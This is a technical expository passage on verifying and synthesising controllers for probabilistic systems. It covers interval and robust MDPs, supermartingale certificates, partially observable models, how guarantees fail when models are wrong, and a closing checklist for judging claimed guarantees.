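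Another of the paper's examples has an exact invariant. A gambler needs a certain number of tokens and chooses between two coins in each round. The first coin wins one token with probability $p$, the second wins two with probability $q$, and tails on either loses everything. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.7$, a gambler who needs three tokens should use each coin once, which succeeds with probability 0.56, compared with 0.512 for using only the first coin and 0.49 for using only the second. The method produces a single program that plays optimally for all values of $p$, $q$ and the number of tokens.

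### What is automatic

Once every loop has a suitable invariant, the method computes the guards automatically. Someone still has to find the invariants, show that they pass the tests and, for lower bounds, show that the loops end. Software can sometimes help with the tests, but the comparisons between formulas that they require are often undecidable. Batz and colleagues report that a verifier called Caesar can automatically check the invariant for the loop that squares x or adds 1. They name automatic search for invariants as future work.

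The method also covers only expected outcomes, including the probability of ending in a given set of states. It doesn't handle general requirements on infinite runs.

### Dividing a continuous space into cells

A real-valued variable such as position or speed can take uncountably many values. A common approach is to divide the state space into finitely many cells and treat each cell as a single state, but two points in the same cell can have different transition probabilities.

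A vehicle on a three-metre track has to pass the 3-metre mark. In each step it moves a random distance, uniformly distributed between 0.5 metres backwards and 1.5 metres forwards. From position 2, it reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.25. From just short of 3, the probability is almost 0.75. If the last metre of the track is treated as one cell, the probability of moving from this cell to the goal in one step lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

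Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, describe how to turn such ranges into an interval MDP. For each cell, action and next cell, it stores the lowest and highest transition probability of any point in the cell. The guaranteed probability of success within $k$ steps from cell $q$ is then

$$v_k(q) = \max_a \min_\theta \sum_{q'} \theta(q')\, v_{k-1}(q'),$$

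where $\theta$ ranges over all probability distributions that fit the stored ranges for action $a$. The strategy picks the best action, and the minimum assumes the worst distribution. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound.

For the vehicle, three cells of one metre each give these bounds on the probability of passing the mark within two steps from the last cell:

| | Lowest | Highest |
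|---|---|---|
| Bounds from the interval MDP | 0.375 | 0.938 |
| True probability, depending on the position | 0.531 | 0.906 |

The bounds are correct but too wide, because the calculation can use a different worst point in the cell at every step. Using half-metre cells raises the guaranteed probability at position 2 from 0.375 to 0.4375.

The required cell size depends on how quickly the transition probabilities change from one point to the next. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on this rate. For the vehicle, moving the starting point by $h$ metres changes the probability of passing the mark in the next step by at most $h/2$. If the cell width $h$ divides half a metre evenly, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most $Kh/2$ after $K$ steps. A grid of 15,000 cells, each 0.2 millimetres wide, is therefore enough to compute the probability of success within ten steps with an error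 of at most 0.001.

A solver can easily handle that many cells, but the number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. At the same resolution, two coordinates need 225 million cells and three need more than three trillion. This is the state explosion described in the previous section, but here the required precision also contributes to it.

### Better abstractions and learned ones

Several groups try to get tighter bounds from the same number of cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) compares interval MDPs with two alternatives on problems including a two-dimensional unicycle model. One alternative, the SMDP, was consistently quick to build. With the other, the MI-MDP, computing a strategy timed out in some tests.

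The comparison also included simulations of the resulting strategies, in which success rates were consistently closer to the upper bounds than to the lower ones. A user who relies on the guaranteed lower bound therefore tends to underestimate the strategy, which is safe but may lead them to reject a good controller.

IntervalMDP.jl, a tool in the competition for continuous systems mentioned in the previous section, runs on an ordinary desktop processor with 16 GB of memory. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) measures the tool's precision by the average gap between its upper and lower bounds over all cells. A small average can hide large gaps in some cells. With 1,000 cells and an average gap of 0.01, ten cells may still have bounds of 0 and 1, so a user should check the bounds for the cell where the system starts.

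When the system's equations are unknown, Zhang and Soudjani estimate the transition probabilities from observed steps. Their estimator places a small bump around each observation and adds up the bumps, so it doesn't assume a particular formula for the movement or the noise. They also estimate the Lipschitz constant from data, whereas many earlier methods required the user to know it.

With $n$ observations in $d$ dimensions, the errors provably shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+d)}$. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities vary smoothly, and it is asymptotic, leaving out terms that become negligible as $n$ grows. The guarantee for a particular finite data set is therefore weaker than the PAC guarantees for finite MDPs, whose stated error probability holds for the data actually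 collected.

### Supermartingale certificates

Another approach avoids building a finite model. It looks for a function $V$ that assigns a non-negative number to every state and measures how dangerous that state is. Suppose a system has to reach a goal region without entering an unsafe region, which researchers call a reach-avoid requirement. For a given strategy and a number $\beta$ greater than 1, three conditions are enough:

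1. $V$ is at most 1 in every starting state.
2. $V$ is at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state.
3. In every state outside the goal where $V$ is below $\beta$, the average value of $V$ after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed positive amount.

The strategy then reaches the goal safely with probability at least $1 - 1/\beta$. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same bound for continuous-time systems, where the third condition concerns the average rate of change of $V$.

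A quantity that never rises on average is a supermartingale. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less, at most a fraction $1/\beta$ of runs can ever reach a value of $\beta$, because otherwise the average would have risen above 1. The remaining runs can't stay outside the goal forever, because the average of $V$ would keep falling by the fixed amount and eventually become negative. Certificates for finite MDPs use the same kind of inequality, but here a formula replaces the list of values.

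For example, suppose that a robot's strategy changes its distance $x$ from a charger to either $0.4x$ or $1.2x$ in each step, with equal probability. It starts at most 2 metres away, succeeds when the distance is at most 1, and fails when it is 20 or more. Three candidates for $V$ give very different results:

| $V(x)$ | Average change in one step | Proved probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | falls by 20% | 0.9 |
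| $(x/2)^3$ | falls by 10.4% | 0.999 |
| $(x/2)^4$ | rises by about 5% | none |

The first two are valid certificates for the same strategy, but one bounds the risk at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand. The last does not meet the third condition; if it did, it would prove 0.9999.

### A neural network proposes, a verifier checks

For a robot with complicated movements, or a strategy that is itself a neural network, nobody can guess a suitable $V$ by hand. According to *VeRecycle* (2025), a study of how to reuse certificates after a system changes, the state of the art is to train a second neural network as the certificate. The training and the verification alternate:

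1. One network proposes a strategy, and another proposes $V$.
2. Training adjusts the networks until the three conditions hold at a sample of states.
3. A verifier checks the conditions for every state in the region.
4. If it finds states that violate a condition, it returns them as counterexamples, and training continues with these states added to the sample. If it proves that there are none, it accepts the strategy and the certificate.

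In the robot example, a learner that proposed $V(x) = (x/2)^4$ might receive the counterexample $x = 2$, where $V$ is 1 but its average after the next step is about 1.05. A smaller exponent would fix the problem.

The verifier can't test infinitely many states one at a time, but it can again use a Lipschitz constant to extend the result at one point to its surroundings. Suppose that at some point $V$ falls by 0.05 more than necessary, and that this margin changes by at most 2 per metre. The third condition then holds everywhere within 2.5 centimetres of the point. If every tested point has the same margin, 400 points are enough to cover a range of 20 metres. With four coordinates of this length, the same spacing requires about 26 billion points, and the corners of each cell are also farther from its tested point. However, the verifier doesn't have to store transitions between cells, and it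 can use larger cells where the margin is wide.

The guarantee depends only on the final check, so a user doesn't have to trust the training, and the networks can come from any method, including reinforcement learning. But unlike an ordinary RL program, which needs only samples, the verifier needs a model of the system's dynamics and the distribution of the noise, because it has to compute or bound the average of $V$ after the next step.

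The alternation may also never produce an accepted certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* describes a common situation in which someone trains a controller and then tries to certify it. If certification fails, they retrain it and try again, without clear guidance on how to improve it. Adjusting the strategy and the certificate together means the counterexamples can be used to improve both.

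A failed search doesn't show that the strategy is unsafe, because the networks may have missed a valid $V$. A successful search proves a lower bound for that strategy only. Dividing the space into cells gives both upper and lower bounds on the best achievable probability, as long as the number of coordinates is small enough.

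## Where the guarantee stops

A tight error bound and a valid certificate apply only to the model. Badings notes in *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2025) that nobody can remove all uncertainty about a complex system. A mismatch between the model and reality can lie in the probabilities, the list of transitions, what the controller can see, the requirement, or how the hardware carries out the strategy.

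### Wrong probabilities

Small errors in a probability build up over a long run. A machine that fails with probability 0.001 per step has a 0.37 probability of running for 1,000 steps without failing. If the true failure rate is 0.003, that probability drops to 0.05. A test of 1,000 steps can easily miss the difference, since a machine with the higher rate has a 20 per cent chance of failing at most once.

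How much an error matters depends on the model and the requirement. In the five-state game, suppose t leads from I to T with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1. "Always t" then takes 26.5 steps on average instead of 14, but it still wins with probability 1.

Badings gives an example in which large uncertainty about probabilities does little harm. A drone flies 45, 50 or 55 km in half an hour, depending on the wind. If the three cases are equally likely, it covers 100 km in an hour on average. If the probability of strong wind can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, and that of weak wind anything from 0.15 to 0.4, the average is still at least 96.5 km.

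The orchard game is much more sensitive. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each die face range from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The highest winning probability that the players can guarantee fell from 0.6314 to 0.4315. With the most favourable die in this range, their best winning probability rose to 0.7961. The die's probabilities affected the players' chance of winning much more than their strategy did.

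A designer can test any model this way, by replacing each doubtful number with a range and solving the model again.

### Solving for the worst case

An MDP with such ranges is an interval MDP. It is a special case of a robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities can come from a set of any shape. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe solving a robust MDP as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature. The player chooses an action, and nature then chooses the worst probabilities the set allows. A robust strategy achieves the best result against this opponent.

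Robust value iteration uses the max–min update described earlier for continuous spaces divided into cells. With ranges, finding the worst probabilities takes little more than sorting:

1. Give every successor its lowest allowed probability.
2. Sort the successors from the lowest value to the highest.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in this order, filling each successor up to its upper limit before moving to the next.

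Suppose that in state T of the five-state game, t leads to failure with probability 0.01 to 0.05, to B with 0.1 to 0.3, and to the goal with 0.7 to 0.9. The lowest values add up to 0.81, which leaves 0.19 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.04 of this goes to failure, which brings it to its upper limit, and the other 0.15 goes to B. The probabilities are then 0.05 for failure, 0.25 for B and 0.7 for the goal. Under "always t", the winning probability satisfies $x = 0.7 + 0.25x$, which gives 0.933. In the best case it is 0.989.

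The bound of 0.933 also holds if the probabilities change during the game, provided they stay within their ranges. Suilen and colleagues cite a result by Iyengar that changing the probabilities between visits to a state doesn't make the worst case any worse, as long as the probabilities for different states and actions are chosen independently.

This independence keeps the problem easy to solve, but it can make the answer too pessimistic. In the orchard game, nature can use a different die in every position. It always favours the raven, and once the apples are gone it also favours the apple face, which then has no effect. A real die has the same probabilities all game, so the players' true chance may be well above 0.4315. Requiring nature to use the same die in every position would give a more accurate answer, but the general problem is then NP-hard.

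### Ranges from data

When the ranges are unknown, a program can estimate them from samples. In their work on learning with few samples, Baier and colleagues put a margin on both sides of each observed frequency. They calculate the margin much as Ashok and colleagues do for their cautious estimate, again dividing the permitted probability of error $\delta$ among the uncertain transitions. The five-state game has six uncertain transitions, so with $\delta = 0.001$ and 1,000 tries per action, each estimate has a margin of 0.069.

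*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that such guarantees weaken as models grow because the permitted error has to cover more transitions. That effect is modest here, since even with a million uncertain transitions the margin is only 0.10 if each action has been tried 1,000 times. The greater difficulty is trying each action that often, because a fixed number of runs visits most states of a large model rarely or never.

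With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the ranges contain the true values, and the robust strategy then does at least as well in the real process as its computed value. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives this guarantee for all states at once. At 99.9 per cent confidence, up to one data set in a thousand can produce a false bound, and the user can't tell which one. The process must also stay the same during and after data collection, unless the designer widens the ranges to allow for changes.

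### How much performance the ranges give away

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) measured how much certified performance is lost in this way. In one of its problems, a Mars rover crosses a grid and fails if it makes too many moves without successfully transmitting over one of two unreliable channels. Whether a transmission succeeds depends on the rover's position, in a known way, and on a few unknown parameters that are the same everywhere.

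Ordinary ranges leave out this connection, which Schnitzer and colleagues use to rule out impossible combinations of probabilities. Suppose one transition has probability $\theta$ and another, elsewhere in the model, has probability $1-\theta$. If the data gives both a range from 0.4 to 0.7, the ranges allow both probabilities to be 0.7, although no value of $\theta$ does. Combining the ranges shows that $\theta$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so both transitions get a narrower range. For larger models, a series of linear programs narrows the ranges in the same way.

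They sampled 100,000 runs of each problem and computed bounds, at 99.9 per cent confidence, for the strategy that is optimal in the true model:

| Problem | True value, roughly | Ordinary ranges | Ranges with shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, 50 × 50 grid: probability of success | 0.50 | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision, 200 × 40 grid: probability of success | 0.81 | 0.628 to 0.92 | 0.754 to 0.85 |
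| Betting game, 50 rounds: expected coins | 27 | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

The true values follow from the relative gaps that the paper reports. For the rover, ordinary ranges can't guarantee any success at all, even though they already pool the data for transitions with identical formulas. Using the shared parameters reduces the loss to about 0.01 and takes only slightly longer, 115 seconds instead of 92. (The published results for a larger underwater glider problem look wrong, since the narrower interval lies outside the wider one that should contain it.)

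The method also tests the model. If the two ranges in the small example were both 0.6 to 0.8, no value of $\theta$ would fit, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. When the assumed connection is correct, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most $\delta$, so finding one is strong evidence that the model is wrong. The narrower bounds can be trusted only if the assumed connection is correct, and data that fits the connection doesn't prove it.

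### Transitions that nobody listed

Leaving out a transition can do more damage than getting its probability wrong. Suppose a model contains no way for a machine to fail, so the probability that it never fails is 1 in the model. If the real machine has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at every step, it survives 10,000 steps with probability 0.99 and a million steps with probability 0.37. The probability that it never fails is 0, as it would be for any fixed positive chance of failure at each step.

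An interval MDP gives each transition probability a range instead of an exact value, but someone still has to know the complete list of successors. In the usual definition, according to Suilen and colleagues, a transition either has a positive lower limit on its probability or doesn't exist. This keeps the graph analysis valid, but the ranges can't account for a transition missing from the list.

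Schnitzer and colleagues note that, for reachability, robust value iteration can also handle probability ranges that start at 0, so a designer can add a failure that may or may not be possible. If taking t in state I of the five-state game can lead to failure with probability between 0 and 0.001, taken from the probability of staying in I, "always t" still wins with probability at least 0.988. The winning probability drops only slightly because the game soon ends.

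If a recorded run of the real system contains even one step that has probability 0 in the model, the model's list of possible transitions is incomplete. Finding no such step is much weaker evidence that the list is complete. After 10,000 steps without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure per step is below about 0.0003. At that rate, the machine would survive another 100 steps with probability 0.97, but another 10,000 with probability only 0.05. A learner that has never seen a particular transition faces the same limit.

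### States the controller cannot see

An optimal strategy for an MDP may use information that the real controller doesn't have. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two doors hides a prize, and the player may open only one door. If the state includes the position of the prize, a model checker correctly finds a strategy that wins with probability 1, but a player who doesn't know where the prize is wins with probability 0.5.

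A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a list of observations and specifies which one the controller receives in each state. The strategy can use only past observations and actions. From these, the controller can calculate a belief, which is the probability of being in each state given that history.

Hiding information sometimes makes little difference. Volk and colleagues hid the number of pieces of fruit on each tree in the orchard game, and the best winning probability stayed the same because players can count what they have picked. They then added a thief who takes a random amount of fruit before the game. With the thief, players win with probability 0.66574 if they can see how much fruit is on each tree and 0.65986 if they can't.

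Storm could solve this case by exploring the possible beliefs, but no program can solve every case that has no deadline, because it is undecidable whether some strategy stays safe with a probability above a given threshold. With a deadline, there are only finitely many histories, so a program can in principle try every deterministic strategy.

The difficulty arises even when the controller receives no observations, so a strategy is just a sequence of actions. Each action changes the belief by fixed arithmetic, and the probabilities in the belief can be arbitrarily long fractions. For example, a probability of $1/2^k$ can represent a counter with the value $k$, and an action that halves this probability adds one to the counter. A finite POMDP can use such numbers to simulate a computer with unlimited memory. A program that could always find the best strategy could therefore also determine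 whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

### What sampling and model checking can still prove

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that finite memory is enough whenever some strategy stays safe with a probability strictly above the threshold. With probability 1, a run that stays safe forever eventually reaches a belief from which a finite-memory strategy can stay safe with certainty. Since the original strategy exceeds the threshold by some margin, enough of its runs to meet the threshold reach such a belief within some fixed number of steps. A controller can copy the original strategy for that many steps and then switch to the finite-memory one.

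A program that tested larger and larger finite controllers would therefore find a suitable one if any existed, but this could take far too long. Chakraborty and colleagues speed up the search by combining three tools:

1. A planner based on sampling suggests an action for a given history of observations and actions.
2. An automata-learning algorithm generalises from these suggestions to a finite controller.
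3. Storm analyses the Markov chain that this controller induces in the POMDP.
4. If the controller is not safe enough, the program looks for a history in the failed runs where the controller and the planner disagree. It adds this history to the learning data and repeats the process.

In one example, a robot on a small grid sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. A controller with four memory states moves the robot right three times and then up and down between two safe cells. The probability that all three moves right succeed is 0.729, and the robot can then stay safe forever.

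As with the neural certificates in the previous section, the guarantee comes entirely from the final check. Storm's check takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. The search is certain to end if the planner's suggestions amount to a strategy that is safe enough and needs only finite memory, but otherwise it may run forever. A failed search proves nothing, and a successful one again proves a lower bound only for the controller it found.

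The guarantee holds only if the model describes the observations correctly. To test whether the recorded state leaves out relevant information, a designer can take the data for one state and action and group it by what happened one step earlier. If the frequencies of the next states differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the recorded state is missing something relevant.

### Requirements that leave something out

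A solver optimises exactly the formula it is given. The earlier requirement was that every order leads to a delivery. If the robot can switch off its order button, it can satisfy this requirement with probability 1 by never receiving an order, so the proof is correct even though no parcels are delivered.

No algorithm can check a formula against an unwritten intention, but a designer can look for the worst behaviour the formula permits. The designer can search the strategies that satisfy the requirement for the one with the fewest deliveries, the longest delay or the highest energy use. If one of them makes no deliveries, the requirement needs another condition. Watching simulated runs of the chosen strategy can also reveal problems that nobody thought to measure.

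### What a probability of 0.99 allows

Even if the model and the requirement are right, a controller that succeeds with probability 0.99 fails about ten times in 1,000 runs. The risk adds up over runs, as it did for shields. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 1,000 succeed is about 0.00004.

Failures may also happen together. Suppose the roads are icy on one day in a hundred, and every delivery robot fails on those days and succeeds on all others. A single run on a random day succeeds with probability 0.99, but a company with 1,000 robots loses all of them on the first icy day. The probability for a single run would also be 0.99 if the robots failed independently, at an average of ten a day.

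The guarantee also applies to a particular starting state. In the orchard game, the players can win with probability 0.63 from the start. Volk and colleagues find that the best probability of winning is 0.32 if we count only games in which the raven comes within one step of the orchard. A controller that meets its requirement on average can therefore be likely to fail partway through a run, so an operator deciding whether to intervene needs the value of the current state.

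### Delays and disturbances

A strategy can also fail because the hardware doesn't carry it out as modelled. In the five-state game, the strategy "t in I, b in B" wins with probability 0.9. If a slow sensor makes the controller act on the previous state, the strategy can loop. When the player arrives in B from T, the controller plays t, the action for T, and the player moves to I. The controller then plays b, the action for B, which leads back to B, and then t, the action for I, so the player moves between I and B forever. The probability of winning falls to 0.8, and the other 20 per cent of games never end. "Always t" isn't affected because it doesn't use the sensor.

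A designer can include a known delay by storing the previous state as part of the current one, which makes the model larger. Occasional disturbances are harder to include because their probabilities may be unknown. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts disturbances instead of assigning them probabilities. A disturbance replaces the action that the strategy chose, as when a gust of wind pushes a drone sideways. The breaking point of a strategy is the smallest number of disturbances that can make it violate its requirement.

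For example, suppose that the player must win the five-state game with probability above 0.6, and that a disturbance can swap t and b:

| Strategy | Breaking point, worst case | Breaking point, average |
|---|---|---|
| t in I, b in B | 1 | 0.75 |
| always t | 2 | 1.55 |

One disturbance in I sends the first strategy to B, where it gambles and wins only half the time. "Always t" would return from B to I, so an opponent has to disturb it again in B. The averages are lower because an opponent can reduce the overall probability of winning to 0.6 by disturbing only some of the games.

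Grover and colleagues show how to compute these numbers for a given strategy and find the most resilient one. For a memoryless deterministic strategy, the average version can be computed in polynomial time, while their worst-case algorithm uses polynomial space and may take much longer. When it takes infinitely many disturbances to break a strategy, they measure how frequent the disturbances must be.

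A breaking point of 2 is useful only if someone can judge whether two disturbances in one run are plausible. Logs from the real hardware can help by showing how often the executed action differed from the one the strategy prescribed. The method also assumes that the rest of the model is correct, and it counts all disturbances equally.

### What training in the real environment changes

Training in a simulator has all of these problems, since the simulator is also a model. Training in the real environment reduces some of them:

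| Problem | Effect of training in the real environment |
|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | Smaller, because the samples follow the real probabilities |
| Unlisted transitions | Smaller, but only for events common enough to occur in training |
| Hidden state | The learner gets the real observations, but it may need memory to use them well |
| Misstated requirement | Unchanged, because the reward can leave out the same things as a formula |
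| Delays and disturbances | Smaller for those that occur in training |
| Changes after training | Unchanged |

This improves the strategy, but a guarantee still needs separate evidence. One option is to test the finished strategy statistically, as described earlier, but with real runs instead of simulated ones. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* develops guarantees of this kind, which need no list of states or transitions and also work for continuous systems. In a comparison on grids, these guarantees stayed close to the measured safety level as the grid grew, while those from an interval MDP became much looser. However, they need an assumption about how performance is measured that the interval method doesn't.

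Real runs are expensive, however, and a learner that has to discover dangerous transitions by experience may have an accident each time it tries one. A model lets a designer study events that are too rare or harmful to sample, but only if someone thought to include them.

### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

1. Does the number describe one strategy, the best strategy, all strategies or only a training procedure?
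2. What is the exact requirement, including the starting state and any deadline or discount factor? What is the worst behaviour that would still satisfy it?
3. How large is the proved numerical error, and can someone else check the result?
4. Where do the transition probabilities come from, and how far does the number fall when they vary within plausible ranges?
5. Who listed the possible transitions, and has anyone compared the list with recorded runs of the real system?
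6. If the guarantee rests on data, what is the confidence level, and which assumptions does it need, such as a smallest transition probability or a process that doesn't change?
7. Does the strategy use only information that the controller will have, at the time when it will have it?
8. Is the deployed controller the one that somebody checked, with the same random choices, and how many disturbances can it tolerate?
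9. How many runs will there be, how many failures does the number allow over all of them, and could one cause make many runs fail together?
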